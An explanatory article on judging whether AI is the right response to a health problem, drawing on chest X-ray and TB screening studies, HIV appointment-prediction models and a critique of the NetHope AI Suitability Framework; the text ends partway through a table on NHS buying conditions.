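# Deciding Whether AI Suits a Health Problem: Appropriateness Assessment in Clinical Care and Public Health

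## What an appropriateness assessment decides

An appropriateness assessment is a judgement of whether artificial intelligence (AI) would address a stated health problem better than the other options. It comes before anyone builds or buys an AI system. Hospitals, health ministries, funders and charities have reason to make one. Software can now read X-rays, estimate which patients will fall ill and draft clinical letters, but each use takes money and staff time that could go to nursing, drugs or a faster laboratory.

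Appropriateness assessment goes by several names. Chew and Ngiam (2026) merged 30 frameworks into one in *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* and included "Is the AI tool necessary and appropriate?" in its design-stage questions. In *Understanding if digital technologies or AI are the right solution*, NHS England calls the step essential for health services, though the law does not require it. Charities can use the NetHope AI Suitability Framework, a list of 32 questions.

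### One offer, five possible verdicts

On 30 October 2026, US officials and a Ugandan medical supplier launched a scheme to place ten portable X-ray machines with AI software in private clinics, nine of them faith-based. The machines will mainly screen for tuberculosis (TB). Ruhweza (2026) reports in *US brings sh4.35b AI-powered portable X-ray technology to Uganda* that the ministry of health, the supplier and four religious medical bureaus chose the clinics by need, expected use, readiness and ability to pay. The ministry's permanent secretary welcomed the scheme and said the ministry would study whether it was affordable and sustainable, so part of the assessment will take place after the machines are introduced.

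Suppose another ministry receives the same offer for its public clinics and wants to decide whether the software is suitable before accepting. Proceeding makes sense if TB is common, no one is available to read the X-rays, and the laboratories can test everyone the software flags. A small trial makes sense if the software has done well abroad but no one knows how well it works on local patients. The ministry could also fix its data first if its clinics lack the digital images the software needs or the TB test results needed to check its accuracy.

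The ministry could also use something simpler, such as training radiographers to read chest films. Asking people about their symptoms is cheaper still, but more than 40% of people with confirmed TB in India's national survey reported none of the usual symptoms, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). Or the ministry could leave screening as it is because people with a diagnosis already wait too long for treatment. Doing nothing is a valid outcome of an assessment, and Chew and Ngiam list reasons to abandon a project at the outset, including a better alternative, users who will not accept the tool and a lack of money to keep it going.

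The closest thing to an official definition is in *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (ITU, 2023), written by a joint working group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization (WHO). The group wanted a demonstration that AI is "the most suitable option" for the problem, and an analysis showing that it will not needlessly divert resources from proven health interventions. Both requirements compare AI with the alternatives, so showing that a tool works is not enough to meet them.

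The verdict also applies to a particular use in a particular place, not to the product as a whole. One example is qXR, a chest X-ray reader from the Indian company Qure.ai. WHO says that software of this type may replace human readers in TB screening for people aged 15 and over, though the recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. An early version of qXR was one of the three products on which WHO based it. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to use, assessed qXR and 12 rivals for suspected lung cancer in England and concluded that "more research is needed".

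### Four neighbouring judgements

People easily mistake four other findings for a judgement that AI suits a health problem. Organisational readiness means that an institution has the staff, equipment and support to run an AI system. Technical validation tests whether the system's answers are right, on stored data and then in real care. Regulatory clearance is permission to sell a product for a stated use. Health technology assessment is a formal study of a technology's clinical and economic value to a health system, usually against existing alternatives, as McMaster Health Forum puts it.

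A large English trial of qXR shows that a tool can pass many of these checks and still be the wrong choice. The product had European clearance as a medical device. Earlier tests had found it highly sensitive and specific, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that ran alongside the trial. The hospitals had connected it to their image archives and trained everyone who reports X-rays. The trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), then randomised days at five NHS trusts. On some days the software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue for a radiologist, and on the others it marked the images but did not change their order.

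Across 93,326 X-rays, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34 with AI prioritisation. But the median time to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that follows a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days in both groups. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, explained in UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next".

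Some of this could have been calculated beforehand. The team planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 days, but the typical X-ray waited only two days for its report. Even an instant report could not save 10 days, so the rest had to come from faster steps after the report. An earlier and much smaller study, with 49 cancers, gave reason to hope for this. Radiographers read the X-ray on the spot and sent suspicious cases for a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues fairly say that nobody could have predicted their result with certainty. But the earlier study used no AI and changed what happened to the patient next, while the trial's software changed only the order in which X-rays were read. The trial's conclusion covers only this reordering. Both groups had the AI markings, so the trial did not test whether the markings help.

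The English case fails one of the four criteria because NICE had not given a favourable health technology assessment. Malaysia's health ministry has given one for TB software. In *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*, Md Fuzi, Abdul Rani and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of each case found at 1,484 ringgit with software and 1,823 with human readers, and recommended software for high-risk groups. A Malaysian district hospital might have that recommendation, digital equipment, trained staff and a licensed product that its doctors have checked on their own patients. But its radiologist might already read every film the same morning, after which patients wait three weeks for a sputum result. The hospital would meet all four criteria, yet the software would still be the wrong purchase because the money would help patients more if spent on the laboratory.

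Health technology assessment comes closest to an appropriateness assessment, and one that compared every option for one problem in one district would be hard to distinguish from it. The two usually differ in where they start. The Malaysian team asked whether the country should use AI to read chest X-rays for early TB detection, so its question already included the technology. An appropriateness assessment would start with late diagnosis in a particular place, and using AI would have to be justified as a response to that problem.

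### The older medical meaning of "appropriate"

Medicine gave the word "appropriate" a technical meaning long before AI. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to measure how often patients had unnecessary operations or missed necessary ones. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate when its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, "exclusive of cost".

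The method uses a panel of experts, who receive a review of the evidence and a long list of precisely described kinds of patient. For each kind, they rate the procedure from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms). They rate once at home and again after a meeting, where nobody presses them to agree. The procedure is appropriate for that kind of patient if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it falls in between. If the experts seriously disagree, the procedure is uncertain whatever the median. A stricter grade, "necessary", covers procedures that doctors must offer.

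Written out, the RAND/UCLA test for a procedure with expected benefit B and expected harm H is

B − H > m,

where m is the margin. Each procedure faces the test alone, and several treatments for the same patient can all pass. An appropriateness assessment for AI brings in the budget and the rivals. Let V(x) be benefit minus harm, over everyone whom option x would reach if it had the whole budget. AI is then appropriate only if

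V(AI) > V(x) for every other option x, current practice included.

A tool that does far more good than harm can still fail this test if another option would do more good for the same money. The result also depends on what the alternative is, which varies by place. The Malaysian calculation compared the software with a salaried human reader. In many clinics the alternative is a general practitioner with no training in radiology, or no reader at all, and WHO's expert group remarked that comparisons with skilled readers may understate the software's value there. A fall in the price of either option can also change the result without any new clinical evidence.

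The older rule of leaving cost out still protects patients from hearing "inappropriate" when the doctor means "expensive". An assessor who considers cost can keep that protection by reporting separately whether the tool would do more good than harm in that setting and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. If the tool fails only on cost, the clinic then knows that a donation or a lower price could change the result.

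### Kinds of AI, and the life of a system

"AI" in health care covers very different programs, and Chew and Ngiam use the term for everything from ordinary regression to deep learning. A predictive model estimates the probability of a condition or event from data about a person or place, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital within a month. Image-reading programs do the same from a picture. The TB programs give each X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, and mark the suspicious area. Both kinds learn from past cases with a label, the recorded answer that the model is trained to reproduce. A language model is a general-purpose program that reads and writes text. A clinic can use one to summarise records or answer patients' questions without any training data of its own, but it still has to find out whether the answers are good enough for its patients.

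An AI health system's life cycle starts with a problem. People then choose an approach, build or buy the system, test it, deploy it, monitor and update it, and eventually retire it. Chew and Ngiam divide this life cycle into design, development, deployment and postdeployment, while the ITU group divides it into purpose and suitability, validation on stored data, validation in clinical use, and monitoring. Both schemes put the question of purpose first, when deciding against AI wastes the least money and work.

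An assessment can also become outdated when the software changes. In a Bangladeshi study that Md Fuzi and colleagues reviewed, the third version of qXR correctly cleared 77% of people without TB, up from 70% with the second version, without missing more of those who had it. A ministry that had rejected the second version would have reason to reassess, while one that had bought it would need to check that an update performed as well on its own patients.

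### What the accuracy figures mean

In the same study, with a slightly lower cut-off score, the third version flagged 90% of the people who had TB (its sensitivity) and left 74% of those without it unflagged (its specificity). The label was the result of a molecular test on sputum. A developer who used radiologists' opinions as the label would instead be measuring agreement with radiologists.

Apply those two percentages to 10,000 people of whom 100 have TB:

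| | Has TB | Does not have TB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 90 | 2,574 | 2,664 |
| Software does not flag | 10 | 7,326 | 7,336 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the table's columns. The software flags 90 of the 100 people with TB (90% sensitivity) and correctly clears 7,326 of the 9,900 without it (74% specificity). A nurse with a flagged patient needs the top row, which shows that 90 of the 2,664 flagged people have TB, a positive predictive value of 3.4%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is little use here because the software scores 74%, while a program that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

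Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. WHO puts TB prevalence below 5% where teams screen the public, and at 10 to 20% among patients who come to a clinic with symptoms or known risks. At 15% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 38%. They may not stay the same, though, because screening tends to find earlier disease, which looks different on an X-ray. The user chooses the cut-off score, and a lower one catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Users can compare cut-offs by their net benefit, which subtracts weighted false positives from true positives.

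Real programmes seldom collect enough data to fill in the whole table. In Delhi's slums, teams using Qure.ai's software X-rayed 168,568 people between July 2025 and March 2026. The software flagged 18,377, of whom 16,866 completed a molecular sputum test. Of those tested, 877 had TB, a positive predictive value of 5.2%. As The Pioneer describes the programme, only people with flagged X-rays were given the sputum test. The table's bottom row is therefore missing, because nobody knows how many of the other 150,191 had TB, and the software's sensitivity is unknown.

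### Who decides, and whether to build or buy

The Ugandan scheme had a foreign funder, a supplier, a ministry, four medical bureaus and ten clinics, and each would lose different things if it went wrong. The US State Department pays once. The clinics keep half of what patients pay for X-rays to cover their running costs, 10% insures the equipment, and 40% goes into a fund that the supplier expects will buy 10 or 11 more machines over seven years. The plan depends on enough patients being able to pay, which an assessment from the funder's side could overlook. The selection criteria also conflict, because the clinics in greatest need are often not the ones most able to pay.

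In Malaysia, the ministry's head of TB control requested the assessment. In Manila, a charity, Médecins Sans Frontières, ran the screening. Carnimeo (2026), in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, found that staff in Manila thought the software let them screen more people, but at first had trouble with how it redistributed their work. Some residents doubted that the device was reliable. A ministry would not learn about either problem from published accuracy figures, but the people who run the clinics could have warned it about both.

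The decision-maker also has to know whether the plan is to build a model or buy one. Chew and Ngiam ask "Reuse an existing model or learn a new one?" at the development stage, after the question of need. That order is sensible because a team that has begun to build has a stake in finding a need. A builder needs enough past cases with trustworthy labels, and people who will maintain the model for years. NHS England suggests testing on the organisation's own historical data and then piloting in live use.

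A buyer of existing software does not need training data but inherits the developer's choices. Independent testing helps, but it is not enough. In June 2025 WHO announced that six TB products had met its standards, as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) records. However, Md Fuzi and colleagues found that most manufacturers recommend no cut-off score for deciding who goes on to further tests, and the same score gives different error rates in different populations. WHO therefore advises a calibration study where the software will be used, so even a buyer needs some local patients whose true diagnosis is known.

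## The NetHope AI Suitability Framework and its 32 questions

Even testing someone else's software on local patients takes skills that many aid organisations lack. NetHope's *Artificial Intelligence Workshop for Nonprofits Facilitator Guide* (2020) lists technical expertise first among the difficulties nonprofits have with AI, and the accompanying AI Suitability Framework is for people without that expertise. NetHope is a consortium of nearly 60 global nonprofits that, by its own account, deliver over 60% of international non-governmental aid. The framework covers uses beyond health, with examples ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to planning ranger patrols against elephant poachers.

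Leila Toplic of NetHope and Steve Hellen of Catholic Relief Services led the work. Contributors came from USAID (then the US government's aid agency), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of California, Irvine, and charities such as Plan International. Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, IBM and Amazon Web Services, which all sell AI products, also took part. In a May 2019 comment on Vota's blog post *Help! My Boss Wants an Artificial Intelligence Project. What Should I Do?* (2019), Hellen wrote that people from several organisations were testing a draft. The team tested the framework in conference workshops that year and published it in March 2020. NetHope credits the workshops with improving it but does not report what changed, or whether any workshop group's judgement later proved right.

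The 32 questions come in five stages: nine on defining the opportunity, seven on data and bias, six on resources, five on implementation and five on maintenance. Most have notes with examples. The questions are easiest to judge on a concrete decision, so suppose a large HIV clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their next appointment. Antiretroviral drugs control HIV only while people keep taking them, and in South Africa an estimated 30–40% of patients leave care within six months of starting, as Maskew, Parrott and colleagues report in *Triaging Clients at Risk of Disengagement from HIV Care* (2025). The clinic has 1,000 appointments a month with patients in those first six months. Its counsellors have time to call ahead about roughly 150 of these appointments, and the manager would like AI to choose which ones. Teams in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya have tried similar approaches,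 so the clinic can base many of its answers on real results.

### Defining the opportunity

NetHope first asks what the problem is, then how the organisation deals with it today and where that falls short. It then asks whether AI could do better than the current solution or other approaches, and why. The remaining questions cover the proposed solution, its data, whether the organisation can sustain it, how to measure success, whether others could reuse or audit it, and local law.

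A good answer to the opening question describes a problem, such as "One patient in ten comes more than four weeks late or not at all, and may run out of drugs", so that other remedies can still be considered. "We need a model that predicts missed appointments" is a bad answer because it describes a product.

NetHope wants the current method written down as a benchmark and a source of lessons for its replacement. For the imagined clinic, this could quickly reveal a simpler fix that makes the AI project unnecessary. Ogbechie, Fischer Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria*, studied 136,747 people who started treatment with a 30-day supply of drugs. The share who did not return within 28 days of their next appointment fell from 58.6% before 2017 to 14.2% between October 2019 and February 2021, before anyone used the team's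 model. By 2022, local policy had moved most new patients to a 90-day supply, which requires about four appointments a year instead of twelve. If the clinic still gives a 30-day supply to people who could safely have more, it should change that first and then see how much of the problem remains.

Suppose the clinic has done this and still loses patients. The next question is whether AI would choose the 150 better than the staff could. NetHope's notes list speed, accuracy, cost savings and reach as possible benefits, but to answer the question the clinic needs a number for the benefit it expects and a baseline to compare it with.

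Maskew and colleagues tested a model called PREDICT on about 1.4 million visits to South African public clinics. It works from routine records, chiefly past attendance. The researchers counted a visit as missed if the patient did not come within 28 days of the appointed date. The model caught 61% of the missed visits and correctly passed over 67% of the kept ones. Because patients missed only 10.5% of visits, just 18% of its warnings were right. At those rates it would flag about 360 of every 1,000 appointments, far more than the counsellors could phone, so the clinic would have to work from the highest scores. The researchers also grouped patients by attendance history, which a receptionist could do with the register. For patients in their first six months of treatment, their figures give roughly this:

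| Whom the counsellors phone | Calls per 1,000 appointments | Calls to someone who would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random | 150 | 15 or 16 |
| Patients who have ever come over 28 days late, or were late for their last two visits | 146 | 27 |
| The model's highest-risk group | 150 | 32 |

The register figures assume that few patients fit both descriptions, and the samples behind the rows differ slightly. Even so, the register is a much harder baseline to beat than random calling. The model does twice as well as random calling but only a little better than the register, adding four or five useful calls a month. A sensible clinic would start with the register and adopt software only if it did better.

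NetHope also asks how the organisation will measure success. Its notes suggest performance indicators and time saved, but don't mention a comparison group. *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy*, a systematic review from 2026, illustrates the risk. It reports that interruptions in Nigeria fell from 58.6% to 14.2% after the model was added to the national records system. However, Ogbechie and colleagues date that whole fall to before March 2021, and their field test began in April 2022. A clinic that compared this year's missed appointments with last year's could make the same mistake. It needs a comparison group of patients or clinics that don't receive the calls.

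The last of the nine questions is legal. NetHope's notes on it cover whether an organisation may keep local data on servers abroad and who owns the data. A clinic that holds a list of people with HIV needs to know both before it talks to any supplier, and shouldn't leave these questions to the vendor.

### Evaluating data and bias

The first question in the second stage is whether the organisation has, or can get, "lots of data". Later questions cover labels and the choice of training data. NetHope gives the example of a program that finds human settlements in satellite images. Such a program needs sample images where someone has already marked the settlements.

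The imagined clinic might reply that it has ten years of attendance records. That would be a poor answer, because the "missed" label in those records is doubtful. Maskew and colleagues warn that their records were not linked between clinics, so a patient who collected drugs elsewhere could count as having missed the visit. Other patients come back on their own. In *Effect of a person-centered care intervention on return and sustained reengagement*, a study of 24 Zambian clinics, about two-thirds of the 128,910 patients who interrupted treatment returned. "Missed" therefore covers people who changed clinics, came late or stopped taking their drugs, and the counsellors worry most about the last group. Before training a model, the clinic could phone 50 patients whom its records list as missing and find out where they were. If half had gone to another clinic, the project should stop until the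 clinics can link their records.

Blanks in the records cause a subtler problem. In the Nigerian data, tuberculosis status was missing for about half of the patients and pregnancy status for about half of the women. Patients with blanks were more likely to interrupt treatment, and leaving these entries out of the model lowered its accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Illness and pregnancy may themselves predict who will stay, but a blank may also mean that the patient left before anyone completed the form. In that case, the model was using information about the outcome it was supposed to predict. Ogbechie and colleagues add that staff entered data more carefully once the model was in the records system, which would weaken any prediction that relied on blanks.

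The remaining questions in this stage concern bias: what unfairness AI might introduce or amplify, whether the data are about people, which protected attributes (such as gender or age) should not affect the outcome, what the organisation can do about bias, and how the system could cause harm. Asking whether the data are about people is a quick way to gauge the risk of bias. NetHope points out that a crop forecast built on harvests and weather has less room for prejudice than a model built on farmers' behaviour.

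All of the clinic's data is about people. In the South African records, girls and women aged 15 to 25 missed 16% of visits, compared with 10% for older women. A flag would help the younger group if it prompted a friendly call, but would hurt them if staff used it to refuse a three-month supply. Patients who had attended other clinics and had no phone number on file missed 17% of their visits, and staff can't call them whether the ranking comes from AI or the register.

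### Resourcing the solution

Here NetHope asks what the organisation has in-house, what else it needs, where the expertise is, how to fill the gaps, what infrastructure the project requires and which working practices must change. Users should list non-technical resources too. For this clinic, a list with a data scientist and a cloud account but no counsellors would be inadequate, because the software only produces the names of people to phone.

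The clinic can also use this stage to estimate how much staff time the model would save. In the South African data, patients with a punctual record at a single clinic missed 9% of visits. Counsellors using only the register would therefore have to make about 50 more calls a month to punctual patients to find the four or five extra people the model would have found. If a call takes ten minutes, that is about eight hours' work. The extra calls are the better choice if the software, including data entry and upkeep, costs the clinic more each month than eight hours of a counsellor's time.

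NetHope's example of a changed working practice is a new survey to collect the data that the AI needs. Maskew and colleagues could test whether such data improves predictions, because nearly 1,200 patients in two earlier trials had answered questions about their work, their household and whom they had told of their HIV status. A model that used these answers as well as routine records was right 63% of the time, compared with 61% for routine records alone. In both cases, 19% of the model's warnings were correct. On this evidence, the clinic's nurses need not spend time on a questionnaire.

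NetHope suggests filling skill gaps by hiring, contracting a vendor, or finding a university or technology partner that will pass its knowledge on to staff. Even if a university builds the system for free, someone has to run it after the researchers leave.

### Implementing the solution

A clinic that reaches this stage has presumably found a model cheap enough to be a better choice than the extra calls. The five questions cover whether the clinic can maintain a supply of good data, keep the data clean and representative, make the algorithm fair, keep management's support for the whole project, and test the solution at launch and afterwards.

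NetHope rightly warns that ignoring gender does not make a model fair, since other entries may correlate with it. The notes then name technical remedies without explaining them, which makes this part hard for non-specialists, its intended readers, to follow. One remedy is demographic parity, which means flagging the same share of every group. It would be a poor choice for the clinic because young women miss more visits, so equal shares would give them fewer calls than their risk warrants.

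A test plan that only repeats the developer's accuracy figures is weak. Ogbechie and colleagues' model had excellent figures, with 81% sensitivity, 88% specificity and 83% of warnings correct, and they held up on 1,107 patients who started treatment later in 2021. In 2022 the team tried the model in hospitals for 15 weeks, but it scored only 25 people because so few new patients still received a 30-day supply. Their predicted risks ran from 1.8% to 25.7%, below the 50% that would have triggered extra support, so nobody received any. The model may have been right about all 25, but the trial could not show whether its warnings help anyone, because the model gave none. Even so, 36 of the 48 people who gave feedback called the tool useful, so a staff survey is a poor substitute for measuring what happens to patients.

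Correctly identifying patients at risk helps them only if the extra support they get works. Kohler, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-informed Stepped Care (DiSC) to improve adolescent and young adult HIV care*, tested this in Kenya with a ten-item risk checklist. Staff at 12 clinics used it to sort HIV patients aged 10 to 24 into four levels of care. Stable patients got quick drug pick-ups, while those at greatest risk got counselling, home visits or help with transport. Another 12 clinics continued their usual care. Patients missed 8.5% of visits at the checklist clinics and 8.3% at the others. Most of the young people were already doing well and the comparison clinics offered some of the same support, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the checklist clinics handled about 6% fewer visits, with no significant rise in missed appointments or uncontrolled infection.

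Kohler and colleagues found no gain from extra support for high-risk patients, but found that staff could safely ask less of low-risk patients. The imagined clinic might therefore reverse the aim of its project, using a checklist to decide which patients can come less often and measuring success by the number of visits saved.

### Maintaining the solution

The last five questions cover who will fix, update and extend the system, how the organisation will keep access to those people, how it will share lessons, how it will retire the system, and what will happen to the data and code. NetHope wants a maintenance plan from the start, with a fee structure if the organisation is buying. Relying on the supplier for maintenance counts as a plan only if the contract specifies for how long and at what price.

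The Nigerian model shows why the clinic should think about retirement before launch. It predicted interruptions among people with a 30-day supply, and a change in dispensing policy left it with hardly anyone to score. Retraining on the same records would not have helped, and Ogbechie and colleagues conclude that patients with three months of drugs need a different or extended model. The imagined clinic could decide now to suspend its model whenever dispensing rules change, until someone has retested it. NetHope gives no notes with its question on retirement, but it does tell organisations to decide how long to keep the data, who may see the archive and who will delete it. These decisions are serious when the archive ranks people with HIV by how likely they are to lapse.

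### Questions without a stopping rule

The NetHope framework sets no scores, weights or minimum conditions, so a team can answer all 32 questions, several of them badly, and still go ahead. A clinic does not have to stop even if it finds that its data labels are wrong or that a longer prescription would solve the problem.

The framework's workshop makes this worse. Participants use eight sample questions instead of the full 32. In the full list, NetHope asks whether AI could do better than the current solution before asking why. The short list has only "Why is AI better than the current solution?", which assumes that it is. It also omits questions about measuring success, the law, harmful uses and testing. Groups get an hour, with at least one technical expert at each table, and then 90 seconds to pitch a problem and a solution to the room. A group that had settled on three-month prescriptions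 could pitch those, since the format does not require AI, but one that had found its data unusable would have little to present.

NetHope's worked example, TESSA, also sets a low bar for justifying AI. TESSA is a chatbot that Plan International uses to link young people in Asia to jobs. The slides justify using AI by its reach and consistent quality, but they give no figures and don't compare it with an alternative such as an online form.

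None of the 32 questions is about the consequences of a wrong answer, which is odd because USAID, in its introduction to AI for the workshop, uses malaria diagnosis to raise that point and asks how accurate a model must be to improve treatment. NetHope also asks whether management supports the project, but not whether management's enthusiasm is the only reason for it, which was the predicament in the title of Vota's post.

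NetHope describes the framework as "a menu" for people with little or no knowledge of AI who are beginning to evaluate it, and tells them to start with the problem and try something small first. This is a good reason to leave out scores, which could mislead such users because a total added up after an hour's discussion would look more certain than it was. Even without a score, a group that has never considered who will phone the patients gains something from having to answer. The case for leaving out stopping points is weaker. Users don't need technical training to see that a clinic with no one to make calls has no use for a list of people to call, and NetHope could have included that condition in a menu. Users can add such conditions themselves, because the licence of NetHope's *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Suitability Toolkit for Nonprofits* (2020), which contains the framework, allows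 non-commercial adaptation.

### What NetHope assumed in 2020

The requirement for "lots of data" appears in the data stage and again under implementation, alongside questions about labels and notes about retraining. This requirement suited the models a charity could build in 2020, but it is irrelevant to a clinic that wants a language model to draft reminder messages.

Even for prediction, the amount of data was a poor guide to how well a model performed. Maskew and colleagues trained one model, PREDICT, on 3.3 million visits and a second on fewer than 6,000. Given one missed and one kept visit, PREDICT rated the missed visit as higher risk 69% of the time and the second model did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PREDICT did only modestly better with more than 500 times as much data, and the second model had the harder task because all its patients were new to treatment.

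NetHope also assumed that AI would be introduced as a project that someone proposes and someone else can reject. Parkinson (2026) writes in *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* that aid workers' individual use of AI tools was still outpacing their organisations' readiness. A counsellor may already be pasting patients' details into a chatbot without anyone having worked through the 32 questions.

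*SAFE AI.Tools*, guidance for humanitarian organisations, says that a printed tool starts to lose accuracy the day it is printed, though basic questions about an organisation's readiness change less. NetHope's list has aged similarly. Its questions about the problem, the current approach and the people needed are as useful as they were in 2020, but those about training data now fit only some kinds of AI.

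### The framework in 2026

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Develop your organisational AI readiness*, a short guide from March 2026 with advice from NetHope's Daniela Weber, still suggests the framework to aid organisations for discussions between departments about where to use AI. Unlike the framework, the guide also instructs organisations to compare what a tool achieves with its total cost of ownership, meaning everything it costs from planning to retirement, and to "Stop projects that don't deliver value." Organisations can apply that rule only once a tool is running, by which time they have spent much of the money.

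Evidence of results is harder to find. The OECD's online catalogue of AI tools has an entry titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Suitability Toolkit for Nonprofits*, but the entry contains no examples of use, and the OECD does not vet what it lists.

NetHope's review of 11 AI projects gives some indirect evidence on whether the framework's questions cover the right things. In *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (2026), Mandefro covers work from 2024 and 2025, including information chatbots for displaced people, flood forecasts that trigger cash payments and a WHO portal that tracks health misinformation in Africa. The projects with the most impact began with a clear operational problem. Good data mattered more than sophisticated models. For example, a population map from the International Committee of the Red Cross was far less accurate where census figures were missing. The committee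 also struggled to keep staff who could maintain the map and turned to contractors.

DEEP, a platform for analysing humanitarian documents, closed in 2024 although its users valued it. Mandefro blames short-term funding. According to a footnote, the core partners had also moved to other tools.

The review supports NetHope's decision in 2020 to include questions about problems, data, skills and upkeep. But none of the 32 questions is about whether the people who receive a prediction will trust it, or should. Staff at the Danish Refugee Council resisted displacement forecasts when they could not see how the forecasts were made, even when the statistics were sound, and Mandefro treats such scepticism as a legitimate safeguard. A data clerk in the Nigerian trial made the same complaint about the HIV model, saying "I need the ideas behind this".

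Mandefro cautions that the accounts are self-reported and that organisations tend to try AI on manageable problems, which may make it look more effective than it is. All 11 organisations had gone ahead with AI, so the review cannot show whether NetHope's questions help people drop a bad idea. Mandefro also does not report whether any of the organisations used the questions.

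## Defining the opportunity: the problem, the decision and the action

A team can answer all nine of NetHope's questions about the opportunity and still have answers that do not connect. A clinic may have a real problem, good records and willing staff, yet no point in the working day at which a prediction would change what anyone does. An opportunity definition joins the parts. It states the problem, how people handle it now, the decision to improve and the action that would follow. Written as a chain, it has five links:

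1. a problem that someone has measured
2. the cause of that problem
3. a decision that affects the cause and that someone now makes badly
4. information that would improve the decision
5. an action that someone can take in time

A model can identify people at risk, but preventing harm also depends on staff reaching them and on the help working. Suppose 100 people in a district will have a preventable hospital admission this year. A model identifies 80 of them, staff reach half of those in time, and the help prevents admission for one in ten of the people reached, so the programme prevents four admissions. A model that identified all 100 would raise that to five. Keeping the original model but offering help that worked twice as often would raise it to eight.

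### How each link can break

In its *Problems that Matter Exercise*, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), an American non-profit, gives "burnout" as an example of a problem too vague for AI. If a hospital buys note-writing software to reduce burnout without first measuring burnout, it can't tell afterwards whether the software helped. If it instead defined the problem as "doctors spend two hours an evening finishing notes", it could check whether that time fell.

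The English chest X-ray trial broke at the second link, because most of the delay in diagnosing lung cancer came after the report.

The third link fails when the person deciding does no better with the software's help. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI support during emergency calls made no significant difference to whether operators recognised a cardiac arrest. An alert can fail because operators have already recognised the arrest or because they disregard the alert, and these two problems need different remedies.

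Information can also arrive too late or repeat what staff already know. Zhou and Geng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety*, warn that a model built on health records may seem to predict a diagnosis while relying on earlier referrals, prescriptions and notes of a clinician's concern. Such a model mostly detects that a clinician has already noticed something, so it would be least useful for teenagers whom no clinician has seen.

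Even when a tool informs a decision, the action that should follow may not be available. Susanto and colleagues mention a tool that distinguishes two kinds of stroke well enough to decide who needs an air ambulance, but the tool is of little use in a region without helicopters. A treatment can also be missing everywhere. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model of psychosis risk with QRISK3, which British general practitioners (GPs) use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. A high QRISK3 score leads to preventive treatment supported by good evidence. Doctors have few effective ways to prevent psychosis, so even an accurate prediction might help only with planning care or talking to the patient.

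A Welsh trial shows what can happen when a programme does not define how staff should act on a prediction. The NHS in Wales built a tool called PRISM from the records of 300,000 people to estimate each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the coming year. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that introduced PRISM at 32 general practices in random order and followed 230,099 patients. Training sessions suggested home visits and team reviews for people at high risk, but the researchers did not specify how or when practices should use the scores. Staff logged in about eight times per practice, and most practices printed lists, chiefly to meet the terms of a payment scheme.

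Once practices had PRISM, emergency admissions rose by 1%, time in hospital by 3%, and NHS costs by £76 per patient. Survey respondents reported slightly better physical health but were slightly less satisfied with their care. The rise in admissions depends partly on the statistical method, since the untransformed averages fell slightly in the highest-risk groups. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that PRISM produced no savings than that it caused harm.

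A firmer instruction might not have made PRISM effective. The usual action for such patients is case management, in which a nurse or doctor coordinates a person's care. A 2015 review of 36 studies, cited in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, found that case management made no significant difference to costs, deaths or use of services. Buyers could have read that review before choosing software to select patients for case management. Yet tools like PRISM are widespread in primary care, and Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, still describe their impact as poorly understood.

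### Testing the NHS conditions

The NHS buyer's guide to AI gives five conditions for choosing AI in its chapter *What problem are you trying to solve*. It suggests that a simpler solution may be better for buyers who can't meet them. A condition is necessary if AI can't be the right choice without it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough to make AI the right choice. PRISM is a useful test case because it met four of the five.

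| Condition in the NHS guide | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| The problem comes with a large quantity of data that a model could learn from | No: buyers of finished software and users of language models need not train anything | No: PRISM had 300,000 patients' records |
| The analysis is too large and repetitive for people to do well | No: a clinic with ten X-rays a day and nobody to read them may still need software | No: no GP could score every patient monthly, but the scores did not help |
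| The buyer could test the outputs against empirical evidence | Yes: otherwise nobody can tell whether the system works | No: PRISM's developers tested its accuracy |
| The outputs would lead to problem solving in the real world | Yes | No: another option might solve more of the problem for the same money |
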